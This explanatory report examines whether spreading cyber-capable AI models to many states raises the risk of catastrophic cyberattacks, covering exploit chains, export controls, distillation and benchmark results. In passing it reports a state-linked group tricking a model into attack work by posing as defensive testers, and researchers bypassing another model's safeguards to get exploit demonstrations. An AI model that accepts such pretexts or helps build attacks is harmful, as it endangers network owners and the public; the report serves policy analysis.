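# Does the spread of cyber-capable AI models to many states raise the risk of catastrophic cyberattack?

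## The question and the terms it needs

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, especially finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them. Such models arrived in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic. In June the US government cut off access abroad to Anthropic's strongest models, and politicians in several European countries called for AI under national control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Does a catastrophic cyberattack become more likely if many governments get their own models like this?

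### How an attack works

Suppose a freight company's offices share files through a server program that thousands of other firms also use. The program receives messages from the network, and each message begins with its own length. The programmer forgot to make the server check that this length is correct. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. It does no harm by itself, and the program may run for years before anyone notices it.

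An attacker who notices the flaw still has to write code that takes advantage of it. The code sends a message longer than its stated length, so that the excess spills into neighbouring memory and replaces the server's next instructions with the attacker's. Such code is called an exploit. Halstead and Righetti (2026), who work at the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that finding flaws and exploiting them take different skills. In their account, the leading models of 2025 were already strong at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. Models' exploit writing improved sharply in 2026, with Mythos.

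The exploit gets the attacker into the freight company's network, but perhaps not very far. Developers now run much of their software in isolated compartments, so a single exploit may give access to only part of one machine. The attacker then needs other exploits to break out of the compartment and gain administrator rights. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it now takes a chain of three or four exploits to do what one could do in 2017.

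Next the attacker moves through the network. They collect passwords from the file server, use them to log in to the scheduling system, and look for the backups. This stage can take weeks, and an alert defender has a fair chance of catching the intruder. The damage comes only after this stage. The attacker may copy the company's contracts and leave quietly, encrypt the schedules and demand a ransom, or wipe every disk, which stops the lorries.

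Security specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, recommends mapping the chain and looking for its bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. Help from an AI model matters most at those steps, while help writing a slightly better ransom note changes little.

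The flaw is a zero-day until the maker of the server program releases a fix. (Some writers, including Halstead and Righetti, use the term only for flaws the maker doesn't know about.) Once a fix is out, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The freight company may install the fix the same evening or a year later. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and users installing it, and an attacker who works within it needs no secret knowledge. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two major worm attacks of 2017, both used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya.

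A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine on its own. The attacker in the example has to break into the freight company and then start again with the next firm, whereas a worm carries its exploit with it and repeats the break-in at every vulnerable server it can reach. To do that, it needs an unusually good exploit. Halstead and Righetti define an "elite exploit" as one that requires no action from the victim, gives administrator rights or better, and works on more than ten million systems.

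### Who can run a model, and what it adds

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run or modify the model.

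The difference determines how effective safeguards are. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and ban users who misuse it. Screening and bans work only while the developer runs the service, and someone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that attackers who use capable open-weight models can work entirely offline and without any oversight.

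A holder is a state or organisation that controls a cyber-capable model and can run it without another's permission. Paying customers are not holders because they can lose access, as British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly did with Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, according to one member of parliament. South Korea wants to become a holder, and its government plans to train its existing national model on cybersecurity data and have the result ready before 2027, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*. Anyone who downloads a sufficiently capable open-weight model is also a holder, so the number of holders could jump on the day a developer publishes one, without any government decision.

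Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with the model than with what they would otherwise have, such as search engines, older models and ready-made hacking tools. This definition doesn't set a level at which uplift becomes unacceptable. AI companies' safety policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody has settled what these adjectives mean. Most of these policies are about people with little skill. They generally have no threshold for expert, well-funded groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm.

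That gap is a problem here because a state's hackers are seldom novices. With a cyber-capable model, a government that already employs a thousand hackers would presumably carry out more attacks, faster, while one that employs ten might carry out attacks it otherwise could not.

### What counts as a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. The lowest in common use comes from *California SB 53* (2025), a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

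The numbers in the law's definition are more useful here than the rest of it. For cyberattacks, the law covers only cases where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and it excludes lawful activity of the US federal government. It would not cover a foreign military unit that steered a model through an attack step by step, whatever the damage. These limits are reasonable in a law for AI companies, but they make the statute a poor guide to what states might do.

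Halstead and Righetti used a threshold ten times higher in one of the main questions of their survey. They asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that a data-destroying worm would cause at least $10 billion in economic damage in 2026. They counted only economic losses because these are easier to estimate than political or human ones. They note that OpenAI's safety policy is concerned with harm above $100 billion.

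"Catastrophic" can also describe an attack that stops a whole society from functioning, with power, payments, hospitals and telephones down across a country for weeks. The harm from such an attack is hard to measure in dollars.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost roughly $1 billion to $4 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both reach California's threshold, though WannaCry's lower estimate only just meets it, and the estimates include lost sales, which a lawyer might not accept as property damage. Nobody has shown that either worm killed or injured people on the scale the law requires, so whether the attacks qualify depends on their financial damage. Only NotPetya reaches the $10 billion mark, and barely. No recorded cyberattack has caused close to $100 billion in damage, and none has brought a society to a halt.

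NotPetya came closest to causing a national breakdown in Ukraine, its intended target, but the state kept functioning. A Ukrainian official said that the worm had wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. The finance minister put the cost at 0.5% of GDP, which Halstead and Righetti convert to about $560 million, while the head of the country's cyber police called all such calculations rather arbitrary. If the minister was roughly right, Ukraine's losses alone were below the California threshold for a catastrophe, even though it suffered most. Most of the billions of dollars in damage came from richer countries, where an infected machine costs more. Dollar thresholds therefore give more weight to attacks on rich countries, which matters for a question about many states, some of them poor.

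The evidence available depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Attacks that cost a billion dollars have already happened. States were behind both WannaCry and NotPetya, with no help from AI, and this record can help us judge whether such attacks will become more common. There is no record of a cyberattack causing a society to collapse. That would probably also take more than good exploits, because wiping office computers does not by itself bring down a power grid. Halstead and Righetti judge it very hard to cause physical damage by hacking. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm the United States and Israel used to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The whole operation, including its spies and mock centrifuges, cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, according to the CIA's director at the time. So the spread of cyber-capable models could make billion-dollar worms considerably more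 likely while barely changing the risk of a national collapse.

### Holding, using and leaking

Warnings about the spread of cyber-capable AI models tend to treat three separate claims as one: that more states will have the capability, that more states will use it, and that it will leak from them to others. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Holding a model is the easiest to establish, because governments announce their plans. There is also little to prevent it. When Mythos appeared, the Miami Herald noted that AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, no shared inspections and no agreed rules for such a model. But holding a model harms nobody. A government can use it to find and fix flaws in the systems of its own ministries and power stations, which is the purpose South Korea gives for its project. Other supporters of national models have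 wanted them for more than repairs. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China cannot leave in American hands alone.

Whether a holder attacks anyone depends on what it wants. Halstead and Righetti keep this apart in their risk model, which multiplies three quantities for each class of attacker:

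expected damage = capability × willingness × damage per attack

Capability is the probability that the attacker could launch a data-destroying worm within a year if it wanted to, and willingness is the probability that it would do so if it could. In an invented example, a state with a 10% capability and a 1% willingness has a 0.1% chance of attacking each year. If an AI model raised its capability to 80%, that chance would rise to 0.8%, which is eight times as high but still small. If the attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would rise from $10 million to $80 million a year. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the figure for willingness, which no test of an AI model can measure. A model may also change willingness, for instance by making an attack cheaper or harder to trace.

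More use of cyber-capable models need not mean more catastrophic attacks, because states do much of their hacking to spy, and spies usually want the victim's computers to keep working.

An ability leaks when it passes from a holder to someone the holder never meant to have it. Conventional hacking tools have leaked before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within three months attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. A model could leak in more ways than an exploit can. Thieves might copy the weights, outsiders might get into the service through which staff use the model, and staff might take what they learned from it to another employer. An exploit loses most of its value once users install the fix, whereas someone with stolen weights can go on producing new exploits. Closed developers,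 like governments, are at risk of leaks. Within weeks of announcing Mythos, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access to it, according to the Miami Herald.

Model leaks would be a danger even if every holder were peaceful, but they would matter much less if criminals could download an equally good model.

### From a national model to a catastrophe

Several conditions must hold for the spread of cyber-capable models to states to cause a catastrophe. Governments must want the models enough to build, buy or borrow them, and the models must be as good at attacking real networks as they are in tests. Equally capable models must not already be free for anyone to download, or one more national model would change little. Then either a state must attack, or its exploits, model weights or people's know-how must reach someone who will. The attack must spread far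 enough to cross one of the thresholds above, and it must be one that would not have happened anyway, since some states could already mount such an attack without AI. All of this must happen before defenders, who can use the same models, find and fix the flaws.

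## Why states want their own cyber-capable models and how they get them

Governments wanted national AI models long before any model could hack. The arrival of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the American cut-off in June gave them a stronger reason.

### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, a letter from the US Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign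 employees, and it did not exempt allies.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

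The concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the government withdrew a model over a capability users could easily get elsewhere, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible trigger, a worry that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That would better explain the focus on foreigners, but the account comes from a single source.

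The legal basis was new. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. It had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, and its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that using cloud software was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives answers and never sees the weights or the source code. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

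The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Mythos 5 returned at first only to some US organisations, so users abroad regained only Fable 5, which refuses to help with attacks. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic promised officials early access to its future models.

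### Do such restrictions make states build their own?

The best historical parallel is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, while Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that even close allies will duplicate a technology if one state can switch it off. They expect the same with AI, and they note that the French president publicly warned against building on models that might vanish overnight.

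South Korea fits the pattern. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced the national cybersecurity model on 16 July, five weeks after the directive. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fears over access to foreign models sped up the plan. Bae gave a different reason in the briefing, saying that AI makes it easy to find and exploit vulnerabilities and that the country must prepare its defences. Both reasons probably contributed to the decision.

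But the wider movement began before the directive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects that aim at national self-reliance in AI. Its report *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one such project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. CNAS recorded 51 new projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any half-year, and 41 in the first half of 2026. The directive came less than three weeks before the end of June 2026.

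States feared losing access before the June directive. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers, giving 18 close allies preferential access and capping the computing power that most others could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. CNAS says that more countries are training their own models because they worry about being cut off, and that the number of such models has roughly doubled every year. The claim that restrictions encourage national models therefore has decent support, but the effect of the June directive itself is still mostly a prediction.

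Building a model is also only one possible reaction, and the most expensive. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and it points to China's open-weight models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expects countries to turn to Chinese AI. A government that loses access to one model can download a Chinese one within days, while building a competitive model of its own would take years.

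### What governments want the models for

Most national AI projects are unrelated to hacking. Governments also want jobs, protection for sensitive data, and models that handle their own languages well. By CNAS's count, 59% of projects are data centres and other infrastructure, and only 32% involve a model. A country's presence on the list of 67 therefore doesn't mean it will become a cyber power.

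Governments and advisers that have cyber operations in mind may want different things. South Korea wants to repair its own systems, while Zhou Hongyi of the Chinese security company 360 wants a deterrent. At a conference in Beijing in June, Zhou complained that Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations early access to Mythos Preview and left China out, so that Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China couldn't even see the model. Shen quotes him calling for a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" like that of nuclear-armed states.

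The risk depends on whether a state uses the model for defense or deterrence. A defender uses it to find flaws and get them fixed, while a state that wants to deter others has to keep some flaws in its rivals' systems unfixed, have exploits ready, and make the rivals believe it would use them. The same model can serve both purposes, and outsiders would have trouble telling which one a government had chosen. Zhou also runs a company that could presumably expect to help build such a model, which is a reason to discount the alarm somewhat.

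Advice from the founder of the company behind Pegasus, a spyware program that governments have used to break into phones, should similarly be given less weight. *‘You want to control your own AI’* (Collins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the founder advised governments to put national AI ahead of reliance on American models. Governments that couldn't write such spyware themselves bought it, and a private company could sell them a cyber-capable model in the same way.

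Middle powers have much to protect but fewer options, with no leading developer at home. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes them as anxious about recent models and argues that they would do better by working together. Britain is in a fairly strong position. It has excellent researchers and a respected cybersecurity agency, but an American company owns its best-known laboratory, DeepMind. The government has committed £2 billion to public computing, and a consortium of British firms is building an open-weight national model for release in late 2026. The consortium is using Isambard-AI, a machine that draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

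### Renting, running and adapting

The easiest route is to rent access to a foreign closed model, which costs very little. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on a simulated break-in at a company, one full attempt cost about £65. The state gets the best models on sale, with their safeguards, but still depends on a foreign supplier, as users abroad learned in June.

States can also rent access to a company's model by hiding what they want it for. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers got the model to help by telling it that it was doing defensive testing. They broke into a small number of the targets before Anthropic disrupted the campaign, so rented access can be enough for an attack, but only until someone detects the misuse.

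A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to go through the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a domestic computing estate for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A military hacking unit could start with much less. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, its open-weight model of July 2026. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. Running hundreds of copies at once would cost far more.

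Such a model will be some months behind the best closed ones. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy that a state has already stored, but the state depends on outside developers for the next version. Meta's Llama models are the most common basis for national models, but Meta decided that its newer Muse Spark was not suitable for open release, and the Chinese company Alibaba has hinted at a similar change, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index. There were also reports in July 2026 that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. States also rely on foreign hardware. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

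A state can then train the model further for cyber work. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a priority field costs less than $10 million. South Korea plans to do similar training, but starting from Korean models. One of these, A.X K1, has 519 billion weights. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. That was a serious effort, but it used less than 2% of the chips in a typical cluster for leading models. Training on security data can improve a model's existing skills, but it is unclear how much it can improve a model that starts well behind. South Korea's plan would probably give its defenders a useful tool, but it seems unlikely to produce a rival to Mythos by the end of 2026.

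### Distilling, and the dispute over it

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer owns the resulting model and can run it without anyone's permission, but needs access to the stronger model again for each further improvement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April that the abilities of such models might not last as American companies got better at catching distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

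Distillation may be an especially poor way to acquire hacking skill. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive work, so anyone copying Claude's answers would find few of that kind. The explanation is plausible but assumes that Moonshot did copy Claude. Kratsios has accused the company of training K3 on Fable 5's output, but Fable had been on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July when Moonshot released K3, which left little time for such training.

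On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four families of US models since late 2024, and that its famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

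Anthropic had made similar accusations against three of the same six companies in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

China's foreign ministry rejected the American allegations, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller response from the commerce ministry, which argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wants to keep its monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against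 Chinese companies. Xinhua reports no answer from it on the fake accounts. The ministry did not deny that Chinese companies distil, but it disputed that the practice is wrong.

The dispute also matters to other governments, because several of the accused companies publish the weights of their models. Capabilities they extract from American models can therefore end up in models that any state can download. If American developers managed to stop distillation, these free models might improve more slowly.

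### Training from scratch

Training a leading model from scratch gives a state the most independence but costs far more than the other routes. The computing cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Skilled staff are scarce and very well paid. Even a state with all of this would need foreign suppliers. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

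The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for developing and running leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that all fifty top-ranked models come from these two countries and that no other state is on a credible path to join them. The national models that other governments have trained from scratch all lag far behind. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Some are still useful. A Swiss canton adapted one, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it did so better than a Meta model.

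The most likely third producers are probably the United Arab Emirates and the European Union acting as a bloc, because they have plans on something like the necessary scale. The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and they accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as part of the deal. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion, which would include four or five sites with around 100,000 chips each. The American company SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 at a single site. Japan, South Korea and India also have ambitions near the frontier. All of them would train on imported chips, so the US government could slow any of these projects. Nearly every other state will depend on open weights or on a foreign company's permission.

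### What this does to the question

The number of governments with national AI programmes is therefore a poor guide to the number of future holders. To become a holder, a state needs a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, not a leading model. That threshold is fixed, while the cost of reaching it is falling. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a determined state can always build last year's model, and they cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Suppose that a model at the threshold took $500 million of computing in April 2026. At that rate it would take about $60 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. Most states won't need to build their own if someone else publishes a model that capable first.

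Export controls on closed models can't do much to stop this spread. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will find a way round any single point of control, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that the United States can use such controls to stop leading models from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls may fail slowly, and that a country suffers real harm if it goes months or years without the best models. The delay can also help the country that imposes the controls, if it uses the time to fix its own systems. But controls can also make attacks harder to detect. When a government rents a model, the developer can monitor its use and may notice an attack in progress. If a cut-off pushes that government to open-weight models, no outsider can monitor how it uses them.

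National programmes also add to the supply of free models. By January 2026, 43 of the 50 national language-model projects that CNAS tracked had published their weights or announced that they would. Anyone may download, modify and pass on A.X K1, for example. If a government released a strong cyber version on the same terms, every other government and criminal group with enough chips could run it. A sensible government would keep such a version to itself, and would then have to guard it.

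## What tests show about the models' hacking ability

A state that obtained a model as good as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 would have a tool that can turn a known browser flaw into working attack code nearly half the time and can take over a small, poorly defended network without human guidance. Nobody was trying to stop the model in these tests. The tests also measured the model working alone, whereas a state would probably give it to people who already know how to hack.

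### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses the two skills separately in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

A model that finds the missing length check in the freight company's server can show that the flaw is real by writing a message that crashes the server. Anthropic points out that such a message, called a proof of concept, shows only that someone can reach the flaw. An attacker who wants to copy files or move to other machines needs the server to keep running.

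Many earlier tests measured only whether a model could crash a program. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 old flaws and must use each one to crash the affected program. The best models now score so close to the maximum that the test is of little use for comparing them.

### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests leading models, sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty, and no model could solve the expert ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests a single skill, and a real attack requires dozens of steps on many machines.

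*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets beyond causing a crash. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs the programs in web pages. V8 runs on billions of devices and has strong protections, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The model gets a description of the flaw and the code of the fix, so, like an attacker working within the patch gap, it doesn't have to find the flaw.

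The score counts how many of 16 capabilities the model demonstrates, which are grouped into five tiers. In the first tier, the model only has to make V8 run the faulty lines of code. In the second, it has to crash the faulty version with an input that doesn't crash the repaired version. In the third, it gains control over some of V8's own memory, and in the fourth it breaks out into the memory of the whole program. The fifth tier is arbitrary code execution, which means the program runs whatever instructions the attacker chooses. A grading program checks the steps using random values that change every time, so a model can't pass by claiming success. A model that reaches the fifth tier still hasn't taken over the computer, because Chrome keeps V8 inside a further compartment.

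Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, describes AISI's range The Last Ones, which imitates a company with about 20 machines in four parts of a network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders deliberately left a route through it. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. Ranges show whether a model can plan over many hours and recover from its mistakes. These two can't show whether it would get past an alert security team, because neither includes one.

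### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The early version never finished Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version with the same name, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, some of the improvement could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

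The two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion about how it compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the end of April, AISI found that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (later revised to 3), against 3 of 10 for the early version of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected, but the comparison didn't include the later version. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several other tests used to compare them, which hid the difference between them.

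On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on one, and only when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's own software for coding agents. None of the other seven public models reached it. In the benchmark's public ranking, where testers gave occasional hints, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder. Without hints, Mythos Preview's average score fell only from 9.90 to 9.55 out of 16.

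Anthropic saw an even larger jump in its own test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but even its low end is clearly ahead of the trend.

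The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, partly because models already score near the maximum on every benchmark for it. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code, so there may not have been much left to find.

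Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them more by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Its skill at exploitation helps, because exploiting a flaw shows that it is real. An attacker benefits more from a gain concentrated in exploitation than from an equal gain in finding and exploiting flaws, because earlier models were weakest at building exploits.

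### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, meaning the time a human expert would need for them. In one of its test sets, it measured this time for over a third of the puzzles and estimated it for the rest. AISI calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

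The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on ordinary software work, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

The pace since February is much harder to measure. Only six of AISI's puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so nobody knows how long a puzzle would have to be before it started to fail. AISI had to limit how much text each model could process per puzzle, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate the length of task a model could handle. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

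### The strongest models since the spring

By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, and the two most reliable had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI found that the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps and reached arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best open-weight model did much worse.

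Anthropic's later models brought smaller gains than Mythos Preview had. Mythos 5, in June, was only modestly better on cyber tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1, in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5, and in November the company reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

The next big jump came on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cautions that Astra could have seen the 41 flaws and their fixes in training, because they were public. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may explain part of the drop. But experts knew or strongly suspected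 that Lee and Brumley's flaws allowed arbitrary code execution, and some of the newer ones may not. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit, which it can't have done from memory.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws in its FrontierCyber test. Some of the test's 226 challenges require a model to find a new vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from Sol's 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. One of the new vulnerabilities Astra found was in a widely used database system, and it let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands with the database's own rights.

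Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs, Mythos 5 37%, and Astra 59%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that scores from different developers are comparable, so this is one of the few tests that can be used to compare progress across companies.

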